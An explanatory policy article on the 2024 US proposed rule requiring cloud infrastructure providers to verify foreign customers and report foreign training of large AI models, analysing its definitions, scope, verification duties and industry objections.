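# The 2024 US Proposed Rule on Identifying Foreign Cloud Customers and Reporting AI Training

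## What the proposed rule was and how it came about

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure over the internet. These companies would have to identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to bar or restrict accounts with ties to particular foreign countries or persons.

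The Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), fills 38 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, starting at 89 FR 5698. Most of those pages are a preamble, in which the Department explains its reasoning, estimates costs and asks for comments. The last eleven contain the rule text, which would have become law. The preamble and rule text are sometimes inconsistent. No final rule followed, so no company has ever had to comply with the proposal. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

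### Rented infrastructure and its abuse

Infrastructure as a service, or IaaS, is the most basic product a cloud company sells. The customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity and chooses what software to run on it, including the operating system. The company owns and maintains the hardware. Customers can rent a whole physical machine or part of one, called a virtual private server. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers, but many smaller hosts also sell IaaS, as do resellers who buy capacity from a larger company.

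Rented cloud servers are useful to intruders as well as start-ups. A hacker in Russia or China who rents a server in the United States gets an American IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, so the attack looks like domestic traffic. The traffic also passes over networks that the National Security Agency may not monitor, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*.

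The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) describes attackers who open cloud accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. President Trump gave much the same account in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the executive order that led to the proposed rule (below, "the 2021 order"). American officials need a subpoena or other legal process to get a customer's details. By the time they have it, the attacker has destroyed the evidence and moved to another server.

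Resellers make attackers harder to trace. When an attacker rents from a reseller, the large provider's records identify only the reseller. If the reseller is abroad and never recorded who its customer was, a subpoena to the American provider reveals very little. Satter and Bing (2023) reported such a case for Reuters in *Cloudzy allegedly offering cloud VPS services to state-sponsored hacking groups*. Researchers at Halcyon, a Texas security firm, had accused a small company called Cloudzy of leasing server space and reselling it to at least 17 state-sponsored hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and elsewhere. Cloudzy's chief executive disputed the findings. He said 2 percent of his clients were malicious and denied that his firm could be held responsible for what they did.

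The practice has lasted longer than the proposal. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in five countries, warns about "bulletproof" hosts, companies that knowingly serve criminals and ignore complaints. These hosts increasingly resell infrastructure they have stolen or leased from legitimate companies, including cloud providers, and those companies may not know.

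Nobody seems to know how common such abuse is. On the day of the 2021 order, the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, claimed that abuse of American IaaS had played a part in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at FireEye and SolarWinds. His statement contains no figures to support this (O'Brien, 2021). Two years later, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a body of industry executives, studied the question at the White House's request. In its draft report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the committee accepted that the abuse was real but found its scale poorly understood and poorly documented. The government officials who briefed it could not specify which kinds of abuse worried them most. The committee's members had an interest in avoiding new duties,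 but that hardly explains why the officials were vague.

By 2024 the Department of Commerce was also worried that foreign attackers might rent large amounts of American computing power to train AI models that could assist or automate their attacks. It cited no instance of this happening.

### How a proposal becomes binding

A federal rule of this kind starts with a statute in which Congress grants a power to the President or a department. The President may then sign an executive order telling officials how to use that power. The department drafts a rule, publishes it in the Federal Register and invites anyone to comment by a set date. Sometimes it first publishes an advance notice, which usually contains questions but no draft. After the comment period closes, officials read the comments and decide whether to revise the draft, drop it or go ahead. If they go ahead, they publish a final rule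 with replies to the main comments and the date its duties begin.

Only the last step, issuing a final rule, changes the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules that companies must obey. Until then, a company can ignore the proposal without breaking the law, and the proposal does not become a rule just because time passes.

The proposed rule's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a President who has declared a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. People who violate rules issued under the act face civil penalties, and also criminal penalties if the violation is wilful.

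President Obama declared the relevant emergency in April 2015, in an order on malicious cyber activity, and the law firm Steptoe describes the 2021 order as further action under it. Trump in 2021 and President Biden in 2023 each found that the same emergency called for "additional steps", which explains the title that the 2021 order, the advance notice and the proposed rule all share. Each delegated his IEEPA powers to the Secretary of Commerce for this purpose and told the Secretary to propose regulations by a deadline, but neither set a deadline for finishing them.

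### From the 2021 order to the close of comments

Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), described it as one of a flurry of late national security actions and noted that the Biden administration announced a temporary pause on regulatory actions the next day. It was unclear whether the new officials would carry out the order.

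The order gave the Secretary 180 days to propose two things. One was a set of minimum standards by which providers would verify any foreign person who opens or keeps an account. Here the White House was fairly specific about the records a provider should hold:

- the person's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or virtual currency wallets
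- an email address and telephone contact details
- the IP addresses from which the person reached or managed the account, with the date and time of each use.

The Secretary had to weigh the burden on providers and limit outsiders' access to the records. The Secretary could also exempt providers or types of account, for example, after finding that they followed good security practices to prevent abuse.

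The proposed rule also set out a procedure for "special measures". After consulting the heads of other departments, the Secretary could prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them if a significant number of people in a foreign country were obtaining or reselling American IaaS for malicious use, or if a particular foreign person had a pattern of doing so.

The 180 days ran out on 18 July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September the Department of Commerce instead published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), with comments due by 25 October. Its questions suggest how much officials did not yet know about the industry. The Department asked whether a provider could verify foreign customers without in practice checking everybody, whether providers knew who was using capacity that a reseller had sold on, and how they could tell which country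 a customer was in.

Twenty-one comments were submitted. Commenters reported that providers don't all collect the same information before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Commenters generally supported identity checks but expected them to cost a substantial amount, and some thought capable attackers would get around any check. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers.

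The Department of Commerce adopted several of their suggestions in the proposed rule. It dropped the national identification number from the list of required details because it considered checking such numbers unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from the definition of a provider. It also let each provider design checks suited to its own risks, as long as they met a common minimum.

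Drafting took more than two years. In 2022, while it was under way, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce best known for export controls, took over the office responsible for the work. Blumenfeld (2023) reported in *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* that the advisory committee approved its recommendations in late September 2023. In its draft, the committee had found that compulsory identity checks would be unlikely to reduce the abuse.

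On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that expanded the cloud rule. White House (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose a reporting requirement. Providers would have to report any foreign person who did business with them to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to identify the person and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers from selling their products unless the resellers reported such training too.

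Biden left it to the Secretary to define which models counted. Until the Secretary did so, a model counted under the order if its training required more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center. The cluster had to have connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

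A further instruction, with a 180-day deadline, was to require providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers who opened accounts with them. The 2021 order had already named resellers as part of the problem, but the duty to make foreign resellers carry out these checks was new in 2023.

| Part of the proposed rule | Source | Deadline for a proposal |
|---|---|---|
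| Customer identification, with exemptions | 2021 order, section 1 | 18 July 2021 |
| Special measures | 2021 order, section 2 | 18 July 2021 |
| Reports of AI training, including training through foreign resellers | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) | 28 January 2024 |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 order, section 4.2(d) | 27 April 2024 |

The Department responded to all four instructions in one proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on Monday 29 January 2024. The 2023 order's 90-day deadline had fallen the day before, a Sunday, while the 2021 order's deadline had passed two and a half years earlier. This timing suggests that the AI instruction prompted the Department to publish the overdue proposal.

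The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the identity checks to existing "know your customer" duties in other industries when it announced the rule in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The cloud industry strongly opposed the rule during the comment period, which closed on 29 April 2024. The Commerce Department published nothing further to complete the rule.

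### A map of the rule text

The proposed rule would have added subpart D, with eleven sections, to Part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 7 already contained the Department's rules on foreign threats to the supply chain for information and communications technology.

| Section | Matter |
|---|---|
| 7.300 | Purpose and scope |
| 7.301 | Definitions |
| 7.302 | The customer identification program: a provider's written procedures for collecting customers' details, verifying foreign customers and keeping records |
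| 7.303 | The provider's duty to make foreign resellers run such programs, and to drop those that do not |
| 7.304 | Certification of the programs to the Department, at the start and then every year |
| 7.305 | Inspections and compliance assessments by the Department |
| 7.306 | Exemptions, including for providers with a program to detect and deter abuse |
| 7.307 | Special measures against foreign countries or persons |
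| 7.308 | Reports of large AI model training |
| 7.309 | Prohibited conduct and penalties |
| 7.310 | Where to report a violation |

Under Section 7.300, the subpart would carry out both the 2021 and 2023 executive orders. As legal authority for Part 7, the Department of Commerce cited IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, the 2021 order and an older order on supply chains. It left out the 2023 order, even though the reseller duties and the AI reports came from it. The preamble does not explain the omission.

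In the preamble, the Department said it expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule and to give providers up to a year to ensure their foreign resellers comply. The rule text sets no general starting date.

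## Deciding which services and companies are covered

The proposed rule would apply only to US persons that sell IaaS. Whether a seller is a US person is usually easy to determine, but whether a product counts as IaaS is harder, because the Department of Commerce wrote one definition in the rule text and described a much wider one in the preamble.

### What makes a product IaaS

The Department of Commerce took its definition of an IaaS product from the 2021 order almost word for word. Trump (2021), in *Executive Order 13984*, had set out the same three elements:

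- A seller offers the product to a consumer. Free and trial versions count.
- The product provides processing, storage, networks "or other fundamental computing resources".
- The consumer can use it to deploy and run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications.

The definition also covers both virtual servers and whole physical machines, known as "bare-metal" servers. It includes unmanaged products, which the seller only keeps available, and managed products, for which the seller also handles some of the configuration or maintenance. Giving the product away or looking after the customer's settings would not exempt a company from the rule.

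It is hard to tell which services are covered, mainly because neither the order nor the proposed rule defines "not predefined". The natural reading is that software is predefined if the seller chose it before the customer arrived. An empty rented server is therefore IaaS, because customers bring their own software, while a spreadsheet opened in a browser is not, because the customer is running the seller's program.

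In its draft definitions of cloud services, the Department's own standards institute, NIST, had described IaaS customers as able to run "arbitrary software". *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) contains the final definitions. Being able to run arbitrary software, meaning any software at all, is a stricter test than being able to run software that is not predefined. A customer who meets only the weaker test may be able to run just one small program of their own, inside a system that the seller otherwise controls.

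The difference matters for platform as a service (PaaS), which provides more than an empty server but less than a finished application. Finished applications are called software as a service (SaaS). In NIST's draft, a PaaS customer deploys applications it has written or acquired, using languages and tools the provider supports, but does not control the servers, operating system or storage. So the operating system is predefined even though the application is not.

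The rule text adds that an IaaS consumer "has control over the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". If that is a requirement, the rule does not cover PaaS. But the phrase appears in a sentence about what consumers "typically" control, so it may be only a description.

Some commenters on the Department of Commerce's 2021 advance notice asked for a broad definition, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that excluded PaaS and SaaS sellers. The Department replied only that the proposal reflected its consideration of all relevant comments. Neither PaaS nor SaaS appears in the definition or in the Department's discussion of it.

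### The wider reading in the preamble

In the preamble, the Department of Commerce explained that it wanted an "expansive" definition so that the rule would reach the broad range of products that foreign attackers could use against the United States. It then wrote that the definition takes in every service whose consumer does not manage the underlying hardware and instead contracts with someone else for access to it. It gave three examples, none of which is a rented server:

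- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers in many places so that pages load faster
- proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic so that the site at the other end sees the proxy's address and not the user's
- domain name resolution services, which translate a website's name into the IP address of a server.

The proposed rule excludes domain name registration, in which a customer reserves a name. The Department reasoned that registering a name does not give the customer any processing, storage, network or other fundamental computing resource.

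This reasoning uses only half of the definition. All three services provide computing resources, and registration arguably does not. But customers mostly can't run their own software on these services, and the Department did not ask whether they could.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud companies, web hosts and domain registrars, argued that customers of several services cannot run their own software on them. A customer of a content delivery network chooses which files to copy but does not run programs on the network's servers. Any application among those files is for other people to use. Name resolution customers cannot run their own software either. The coalition also feared that virtual private networks (VPNs) would count as proxy services. A VPN customer gets an encrypted route for their traffic and a few settings, such as the location of the server.

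The coalition's reading fits the rule text better than the Department's does, but the coalition overlooks that some content delivery companies also let customers run their own code on the same servers. That service would meet the definition even on a strict reading. The law firm Wilson Sonsini saw the same conflict. Its lawyers thought the definition looked relatively narrow, but that the wider reading would probably bring smaller companies under the rule.

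Under the proposed rule, a service counts as IaaS only if the consumer can run software on it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that blogging platforms and cloud folders for family photos might count, because people could use them to store or process software. That warning overstates the rule's reach, since a photo folder can't run software.

Ordinary web hosting is harder to classify. Many hosts let customers upload scripts that run on the host's server, although the host controls the operating system. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued in 2022 that web hosting and domain registration both met the definition. So the coalition had some reason to worry that others would interpret the definition too broadly.

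The Department had a reasonable motive for wanting to cover proxies, even if its definition does not. Voci (2024), who opposed the identity checks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, described attackers who hide behind VPN tunnels, prepaid cards and pay-as-you-go storage. When discussing the definition, the Department itself gave no example of attackers using any of the three services it named.

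The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposed rule could not legally cover content delivery, proxy and name resolution services. IEEPA, the statute behind the rule, gives the President no authority to regulate the flow of information across borders, even indirectly and in any medium, and these services all exist to move information.

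No court has had a final rule on which to test the objection. Leaving out the three services would remove the part of the rule where the objection is strongest, but the objection would remain because rented servers also carry information.

The preamble would not have become law, but a company whose product the Department named there would still have taken a risk by relying on the narrower rule text. If the company turned out to be wrong, it could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

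### Which sellers count

A US IaaS provider, in the Department of Commerce's rule text, is any US person that offers any IaaS product. There is no minimum size. A US person is any of the following:

- a US citizen
- a lawful permanent resident
- an entity organized under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches
- any person located in the United States.

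The last category is broad enough to make a foreign citizen who runs a hosting business from Texas a US person. "Person" also includes companies, and the rule text does not specify when a company counts as located in the country, so a foreign firm with a small American office could not be sure whether it was a US person. The same definition determines which customers are foreign, since a foreign customer is one who is not a US person.

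The customer identification duties would apply to US providers of "US IaaS products", a term defined separately from "US provider". A product counts as a US product if a US person owns it or anyone operates it in the United States. This includes a Delaware company's servers in Frankfurt and a Chinese company's servers in Virginia. But the Chinese company would have to identify its customers only if it was a US person, for example because it was located in the United States.

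The proposed rule covers an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. A branch is part of a US person because it is an office of the same company, while a subsidiary is a separate company. Commenters on the advance notice had argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order, which was about threats from American products. The Department of Commerce stated the exclusion only in the preamble, but the rule text leads to the same result, because a company organized under foreign law and located abroad fits none of the four categories of US person.

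American resellers are themselves providers. The rule's definition of a provider doesn't mention them, but a US person who resells IaaS is still offering it, and the Department confirmed in the preamble that it meant to include them. It pointed out that the 2021 order called for checks on both lessees and sub-lessees, who rent from someone who is already renting.

A US reseller would therefore have to identify its own customers. A company that only resells could reduce this work by adopting the original provider's customer identification program, if the provider agrees. A foreign reseller, meaning a foreign person who opens an account to resell, would not count as a provider, so the rule would affect it only through the US company that supplies it.

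The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that this arrangement does not account for which company holds the customer's information. A company that owns servers may never learn who uses them. If a reseller made the sale, the reseller collects the payment and keeps the contact details, and it has good reason not to share them with a supplier that might compete for the same customers. Yet the proposed rule gives the owner and the reseller the same duty to collect this information. The coalition asked the Department to divide the duties according to each company's place in the supply chain, but did not draft a definition for this.

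The proposed rule partly addresses who must check customers when cloud services are resold. It defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. If a US reseller sells the service, the owner's customer is the reseller and the reseller's customer is the end user, so each company would check someone it deals with directly.

The Department of Commerce confused matters in the preamble by writing that providers need not verify a US person's account unless, among other things, that person resells part of it to a foreign person. It did not explain whether the owner or the reseller would then have to do the verifying, which is what the coalition wanted to know.

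The boundary of reselling is also unclear, because many online businesses rent servers and build their own services on them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted an account to count as a reseller account only if the customer bought the product for resale with the provider's express authorization and passed on nothing beyond the product's own capabilities. Under that definition, a company that rents servers to run a web application would not be a reseller, as long as its users could upload information but not run their own software.

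That is probably the result under the rule text anyway, since a company counts as a reseller only if it offers the rented products themselves to a third party. The authorization condition would make a bigger difference, because a provider would have no duties regarding a foreign customer who resold its servers without permission, even though such a customer is relatively risky.

### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to four products sold by an American company and one sold by its Irish subsidiary. The middle column uses the rule text alone, and the last column adds what the Department wrote in the preamble.

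| Product and seller | Under the rule text | With the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual server, sold by a US company | In. The customer installs an operating system and any software it likes. | In |
| Managed database, sold by a US company | Doubtful. The seller supplies the main program, but the definition includes managed products. | Probably in |
| Content delivery network, sold by a US company | Out, unless customers can run their own code on it. | In, by name |
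| Hosted office application, sold by a US company | Out. The customer uses the seller's program. | Unclear |
| Virtual server, sold by the company's Dublin subsidiary | The product is IaaS, but the seller is not a US person. | The same, though the subsidiary may be a foreign reseller |

Managed databases are the hardest of these services to classify. The seller chooses, installs and updates the database program, and the customer adds data and runs queries. The database looks predefined because the seller chose the program and the customer usually has no control over the operating system. But many databases also let customers write small programs that run inside them, which is enough to make the database IaaS on a loose reading of "not predefined". A cautious company would probably have treated its database as IaaS, especially after reading the preamble.

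The rule text clearly excludes an office application, but the Department creates doubt by stating that the definition includes all services whose consumers do not manage the hardware. Hosted word processors and web-based email both fit that description. The Department almost certainly did not mean to include them, since almost every online service would then count as infrastructure.

If the Dublin subsidiary has an account with its American parent and sells space on the parent's machines, it looks like a foreign reseller. The parent would then have to make it check its customers, even though the subsidiary is not itself a provider. If the subsidiary owns and runs servers in Ireland and sells space only on those, the rule would not apply to it. That gives American cloud companies a reason to serve their foreign customers through subsidiaries that run their own servers.

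### Narrower definitions that commenters proposed

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) criticized the rule's AI terms, rather than its definition of IaaS, as overbroad. It wanted the Department to exclude fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) and to define large models by technical criteria that a cloud provider can see.

NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, did not contest the definition of IaaS either. It asked for voluntary identity verification practices and for criteria aimed at high-risk foreign customers and activity, but did not draft any. CCIA objected to the scope on the legal grounds above but offered no alternative wording. It urged the Department to rely mainly on programs to detect and deter abuse.

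BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, did propose wording. It thought the definition already excluded PaaS and SaaS, because their customers use a platform or program that the provider supplies. It wanted the final rule to state this outright, partly so that American sellers would not carry duties that their European and Asian competitors escaped. Its new sentence would exclude two kinds of service:

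- platforms that customers use primarily for the provider's own integrated software tools and applications
- cloud-based applications that users reach over the internet.

BSA's wording would settle whether the rule covers the office application and, very likely, the managed database. It does not address content delivery networks, proxies or name resolution, so their status would remain unsettled.

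BSA's case is convincing for SaaS but weaker for PaaS, whose customers can deploy applications they wrote themselves. BSA also counted "serverless" services among the exclusions. On many of these, a customer uploads code and the provider runs it on demand, without the customer setting up a server. An attacker can therefore run their own code there, just as they could on a rented machine. BSA described the risk from PaaS and SaaS as low but gave no evidence.

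The Internet Infrastructure Coalition preferred that the Department withdraw the proposal. Failing that, it asked the Department to define "software" as only applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems and networks. Software would be "not predefined" only if the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities. Choosing from ready-made templates, scripts or modules would not count as complete control. The coalition expected this to exclude proxies and blogging platforms that offer only preset features.

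The rule about menus is sensible and would clear up many doubtful cases, but the rest of the wording has problems. Almost any general-purpose program can be used against another system, so the limit on "software" might exclude very little. The phrase "complete control" might exclude products the Department plainly meant to cover, such as a virtual server rented with a standard copy of Windows, because the customer does not have complete control over what is in Windows.

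Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the Department to drop the identity checks. If it kept them, he recommended setting tiers based on a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, and using the Census Bureau's industry codes to decide which companies the rule affects. Codes would be simple to apply, but the Department would have to choose the right ones. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition criticized it for using a code for telecommunications resellers in one estimate, when a code for hosting and data processing, which covers more than 17,000 firms, was a much closer match.

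The coalition's boldest suggestion was to exempt all mass-market products, meaning those designed, marketed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses, from the customer identification requirements. The seller would only need a policy or contract term allowing it to suspend customers it had reason to believe were breaking the law or its own rules. This would spare small hosts much work, but it would also exempt the cheap virtual servers that anyone can rent for a few days and then abandon, the kind of product that led to the 2021 order.

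## Identifying and verifying foreign customers

Section 7.302 of the proposed rule sets minimum requirements for a provider's customer identification program. The provider would have to find out which customers are foreign, collect their details, verify their identities and keep the records.

### Sorting US persons from foreign ones

A provider would start by determining whether a potential customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. If any of them is foreign, the subpart applies to the account; otherwise, it does not.

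A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the ownership interests in it. If another company owns the customer, the provider therefore has to look for the individuals behind that company. The rule text does not define "substantial control", and the Department of Commerce asked commenters what it should mean.

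Suppose a Delaware company that is 30 percent owned by a Brazilian citizen living in São Paulo wants to rent servers. The company is a US person because it is organized under state law. She is not a US person, and her stake is above 25 percent, so the rule would cover the account even if Americans own the other 70 percent and run the business. The provider would have to collect her details and verify her identity. If she held American citizenship or a green card, she would be a US person even while living in Brazil.

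Now suppose she owns 20 percent and has no control over the company. She is no longer a beneficial owner, and if all the remaining beneficial owners are US persons, the account falls outside the rule. The provider still has to learn enough about the company's ownership to determine this. If she were the chief executive, the account would probably be covered again, since running a company looks like substantial control whatever the size of the stake.

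A foreign student living in Ohio who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident still counts as a US person, because anyone located in the United States does. A provider would therefore not treat him as a foreign customer. The rule text does not address what happens when he graduates and goes home. His account would probably stay outside the rule, because the Department of Commerce mentioned only two events that would require a provider to verify a US person's account later: adding a foreign beneficial owner, or reselling part of the account to a foreign person.

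CDT (2024), from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, correctly notes that the rule text does not specify what proof is enough to show that a customer is a US person. Its own analysis of possible proof considered only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out the student. It concluded that the acceptable documents would be a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate, and it ruled out driver's licenses because foreign visitors can get them. But what matters in the student's case is that he lives in Ohio, and a license with a current Ohio address is decent evidence of that.

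### How much to ask of Americans

The preamble and rule text differ on what providers must collect from US persons. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce wrote that every program would require the minimum data from all prospective customers, but that providers would not have to verify the identity of US persons. The rule text requires the minimum data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. From everyone else, providers need only collect the information they have chosen to use to distinguish US persons from foreign ones.

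An American start-up with American owners would therefore have to give its telephone number and payment details under the preamble's version, but under the rule text it might only have to show where it is organized and who owns it.

The rule text is stricter about verification than the preamble, though. A provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. One paragraph of the rule exempts an account only if the provider "verifies" the owners' US status by the same methods it uses for foreign customers.

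Several commenters concluded that providers would have to check every customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider must verify a customer's identity to be confident that the customer is not foreign. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, expected companies to record the location and personal information of all users.

CCIA argued in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that IEEPA does not reach transactions without a foreign interest, and that the rule therefore goes beyond the statute if companies can comply only by collecting and keeping data about deals between Americans.

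The best reply is that the proposed rule would require reasonable diligence, not certainty, and would exempt an account once the provider has established that only US persons are behind it. It is hard to see how any duty about foreign customers could work if providers couldn't ask which customers are foreign. But the reply is much weaker if providers must demand a passport from every American to be sure of complying, and the Department gave no example of a less demanding check that it would accept.

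CDT worried that providers would keep copies of Americans' documents in case an auditor asked for them. It wanted the final rule to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming that a customer is a US person. This would be an easy change, because the minimum records concern foreign customers and beneficial owners, and even for them a description of a document is enough. The Department had asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts that only US persons own and use.

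### Finding the beneficial owners

The Department of Commerce justified the ownership checks on the grounds that the 2021 order requires providers to verify foreign persons who obtain accounts, and that a "person" can be an individual or an entity. This explains why a provider must identify a foreign company, but not why it must identify the owners of an American one. A better reason is that an attacker abroad can easily form a company in Delaware. That company would be a US person, so without an ownership test the rule wouldn't cover its account.

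The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers rarely ask who owns their customers. Ownership information is often commercially sensitive and not public. Even for listed companies, the coalition wrote, the public can see only the direct shareholders, while the phrase "owns or controls" covers at least one more level of ownership above them.

Suppose a holding company owns the 30 percent stake in the Delaware company. If the Brazilian investor controls the holding company, she controls 30 percent of the customer and is a beneficial owner. If she owns 40 percent of the holding company but does not control it, her indirect share of the customer is 12 percent (40 percent of 30 percent), and she probably is not a beneficial owner. To tell which case applies, the provider would need to know who owns and controls the holding company.

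BSA complained that providers would have to search for ownership information on all customers, regardless of size, industry or whether they are public companies. The Department could easily fix part of this problem by exempting listed companies, since few attackers would create one to rent servers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition went further, asking the Department to exempt the mass market altogether and to drop ownership checks for all other customers that are US persons. The attacker's Delaware company could then once again open an account without an ownership check. For foreign companies, the coalition proposed requiring providers only to make two good-faith requests for the information around sign-up and then to ask again each year. These requests could be made by email, and a company could hide its owners by not answering them.

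### Collecting the details

Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain at least the following from each foreign customer and each foreign beneficial owner.

| Detail | Individual | Company or other entity |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name | Business name and all other names it does business under |
| Address | Home or business street address, or a military post office box for someone who has neither | Principal place of business, or an address for inquiries if it is not a business |
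| Place of use | Every location from which the customer will use the product | The same |
| Legal status | Not required | Jurisdiction of organization and names of beneficial owners |
| Payment | Means and source, such as a card number, account number or virtual currency wallet | The same |
| Contact | Email address and telephone details | The same |
| IP addresses | Addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use | The same |

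Not everyone covered can supply all of these items. The Brazilian shareholder may never pay a bill or log in, so she may have no payment details or IP addresses to give. A provider also can't have a record of visits to an account that doesn't exist yet. The rule text links the IP addresses to "ongoing verification", so the provider is probably meant to record the address used at sign-up and keep a log from then on.

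The Department of Commerce believed that many providers already collected this information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that many do not, and that sign-up systems collect at most what a company needs for payments and invoices. The coalition's account fits better with what commenters had told the Department in 2021.

The list leaves out the national identification number, which the Department of Commerce thought unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. It did not elaborate, but a provider with customers in dozens of countries would face dozens of numbering systems, and a private American company might have no way to check a number against the issuing government's register. Providers could still ask for the number if their own programs needed it. The Department also asked whether providers should be able to accept digital identification, and whether any technology could confirm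 a customer's identity while protecting privacy.

Without the number, the list is mostly information that customers report about themselves. Anyone can type in a name and a street address. A bank card is better evidence, because the bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, but the rule text also allows payment from a virtual currency wallet.

BSA wanted to drop the place of use from the information providers must collect. It argued that customers can reach a cloud service from dozens of places at once, so a provider cannot reasonably obtain a list of them in advance. The Department would lose little information by agreeing, because the IP address log roughly records where customers connect from.

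SIIA (2024) objected to the log on legal grounds. It argued that continuous logging would require companies to use a "pen register", a device or process that records the addressing information of communications, and federal law bans pen registers without a court order. This objection probably fails because the same law makes exceptions for a provider that records such information to protect its users from abuse of the service, or that has the user's consent. A provider could ask for that consent in its terms of service.

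### Verifying identity

The provider would then have to verify the identities of the foreign customer and the beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It could use documents, other methods or both. Its program would have to list any documents the provider will accept, explain how the provider will establish that they are valid, and describe any other methods it will use.

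The rule text gives no examples of either. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce asked whether it should require specific methods for all prospective customers, such as email or payment verification. These are weak checks on their own. For example, clicking a link in an email shows only that the customer can read messages sent to that address.

The program must also cover situations in which the provider will seek more information about the individuals behind a new company account, including people authorized to sign for it. The provider would do this only if the usual methods fail or leave doubt about who the customer is.

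All of these procedures are supposed to be "risk-based". The Department of Commerce defined the term to mean that they are based on an appropriate assessment of the relevant risks, including those from the provider's products and customer base, the ways customers open accounts and the identifying information available. Commenters on the 2021 advance notice had asked for this flexibility so they could adjust their programs to new threats. The Department expected the flexibility to keep the burden down.

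The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the definition would instead lead providers, faced with heavy penalties, to demand documents from everyone. The definition lists the risks to consider but does not connect any level of risk to a particular check. A provider selling a service with very little computing power and hardly any potential for abuse could not tell whether it was safe to accept a customer's word.

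This is the strongest of the industry's complaints about section 7.302, because the Department could have answered it without giving up anything. The Department asked whether the rule should refer to NIST's digital identity guidelines, Special Publication 800-63, which grade identity checks by how much confidence they provide. A final rule could have matched those grades to types of product, with a light check for a small trial account and a stricter one for a large cluster of machines.

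The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed "safe harbors" instead, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance. For products outside the mass market, a provider could treat a customer as a US person if any one of these were true:

- the customer signed up from an IP address associated with a US location
- the billing address was in the United States
- the customer certified that it was a US person.

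A provider could also accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to think the statement was false. The coalition cited as precedent a federal communications rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from their program suppliers.

This scheme would make providers' obligations clear, but it would make most of the rule ineffective. Attackers rent American servers partly to get American IP addresses, so they could use one rented server to look like a US person when signing up for the next. Television programmers are also established businesses with a continuing relationship with the distributor, so a false certification is riskier for them than for someone who plans to abandon an account within days.

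Other commenters doubted that the model suited the cloud industry. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that it would be surprising if intricate procedures could move wholesale from one industry to another. Voci argued that banks can check identities because international agreements and policymaking bodies have produced common standards, while the cloud industry has none and foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identity. The lack of common standards would slow checks and give foreign competitors an advantage, but American providers could still check customers' passports.

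Voci also suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from countries with close security or trade ties to the United States, such as NATO members. BSA suggested exempting some foreign governments that buy cloud services.

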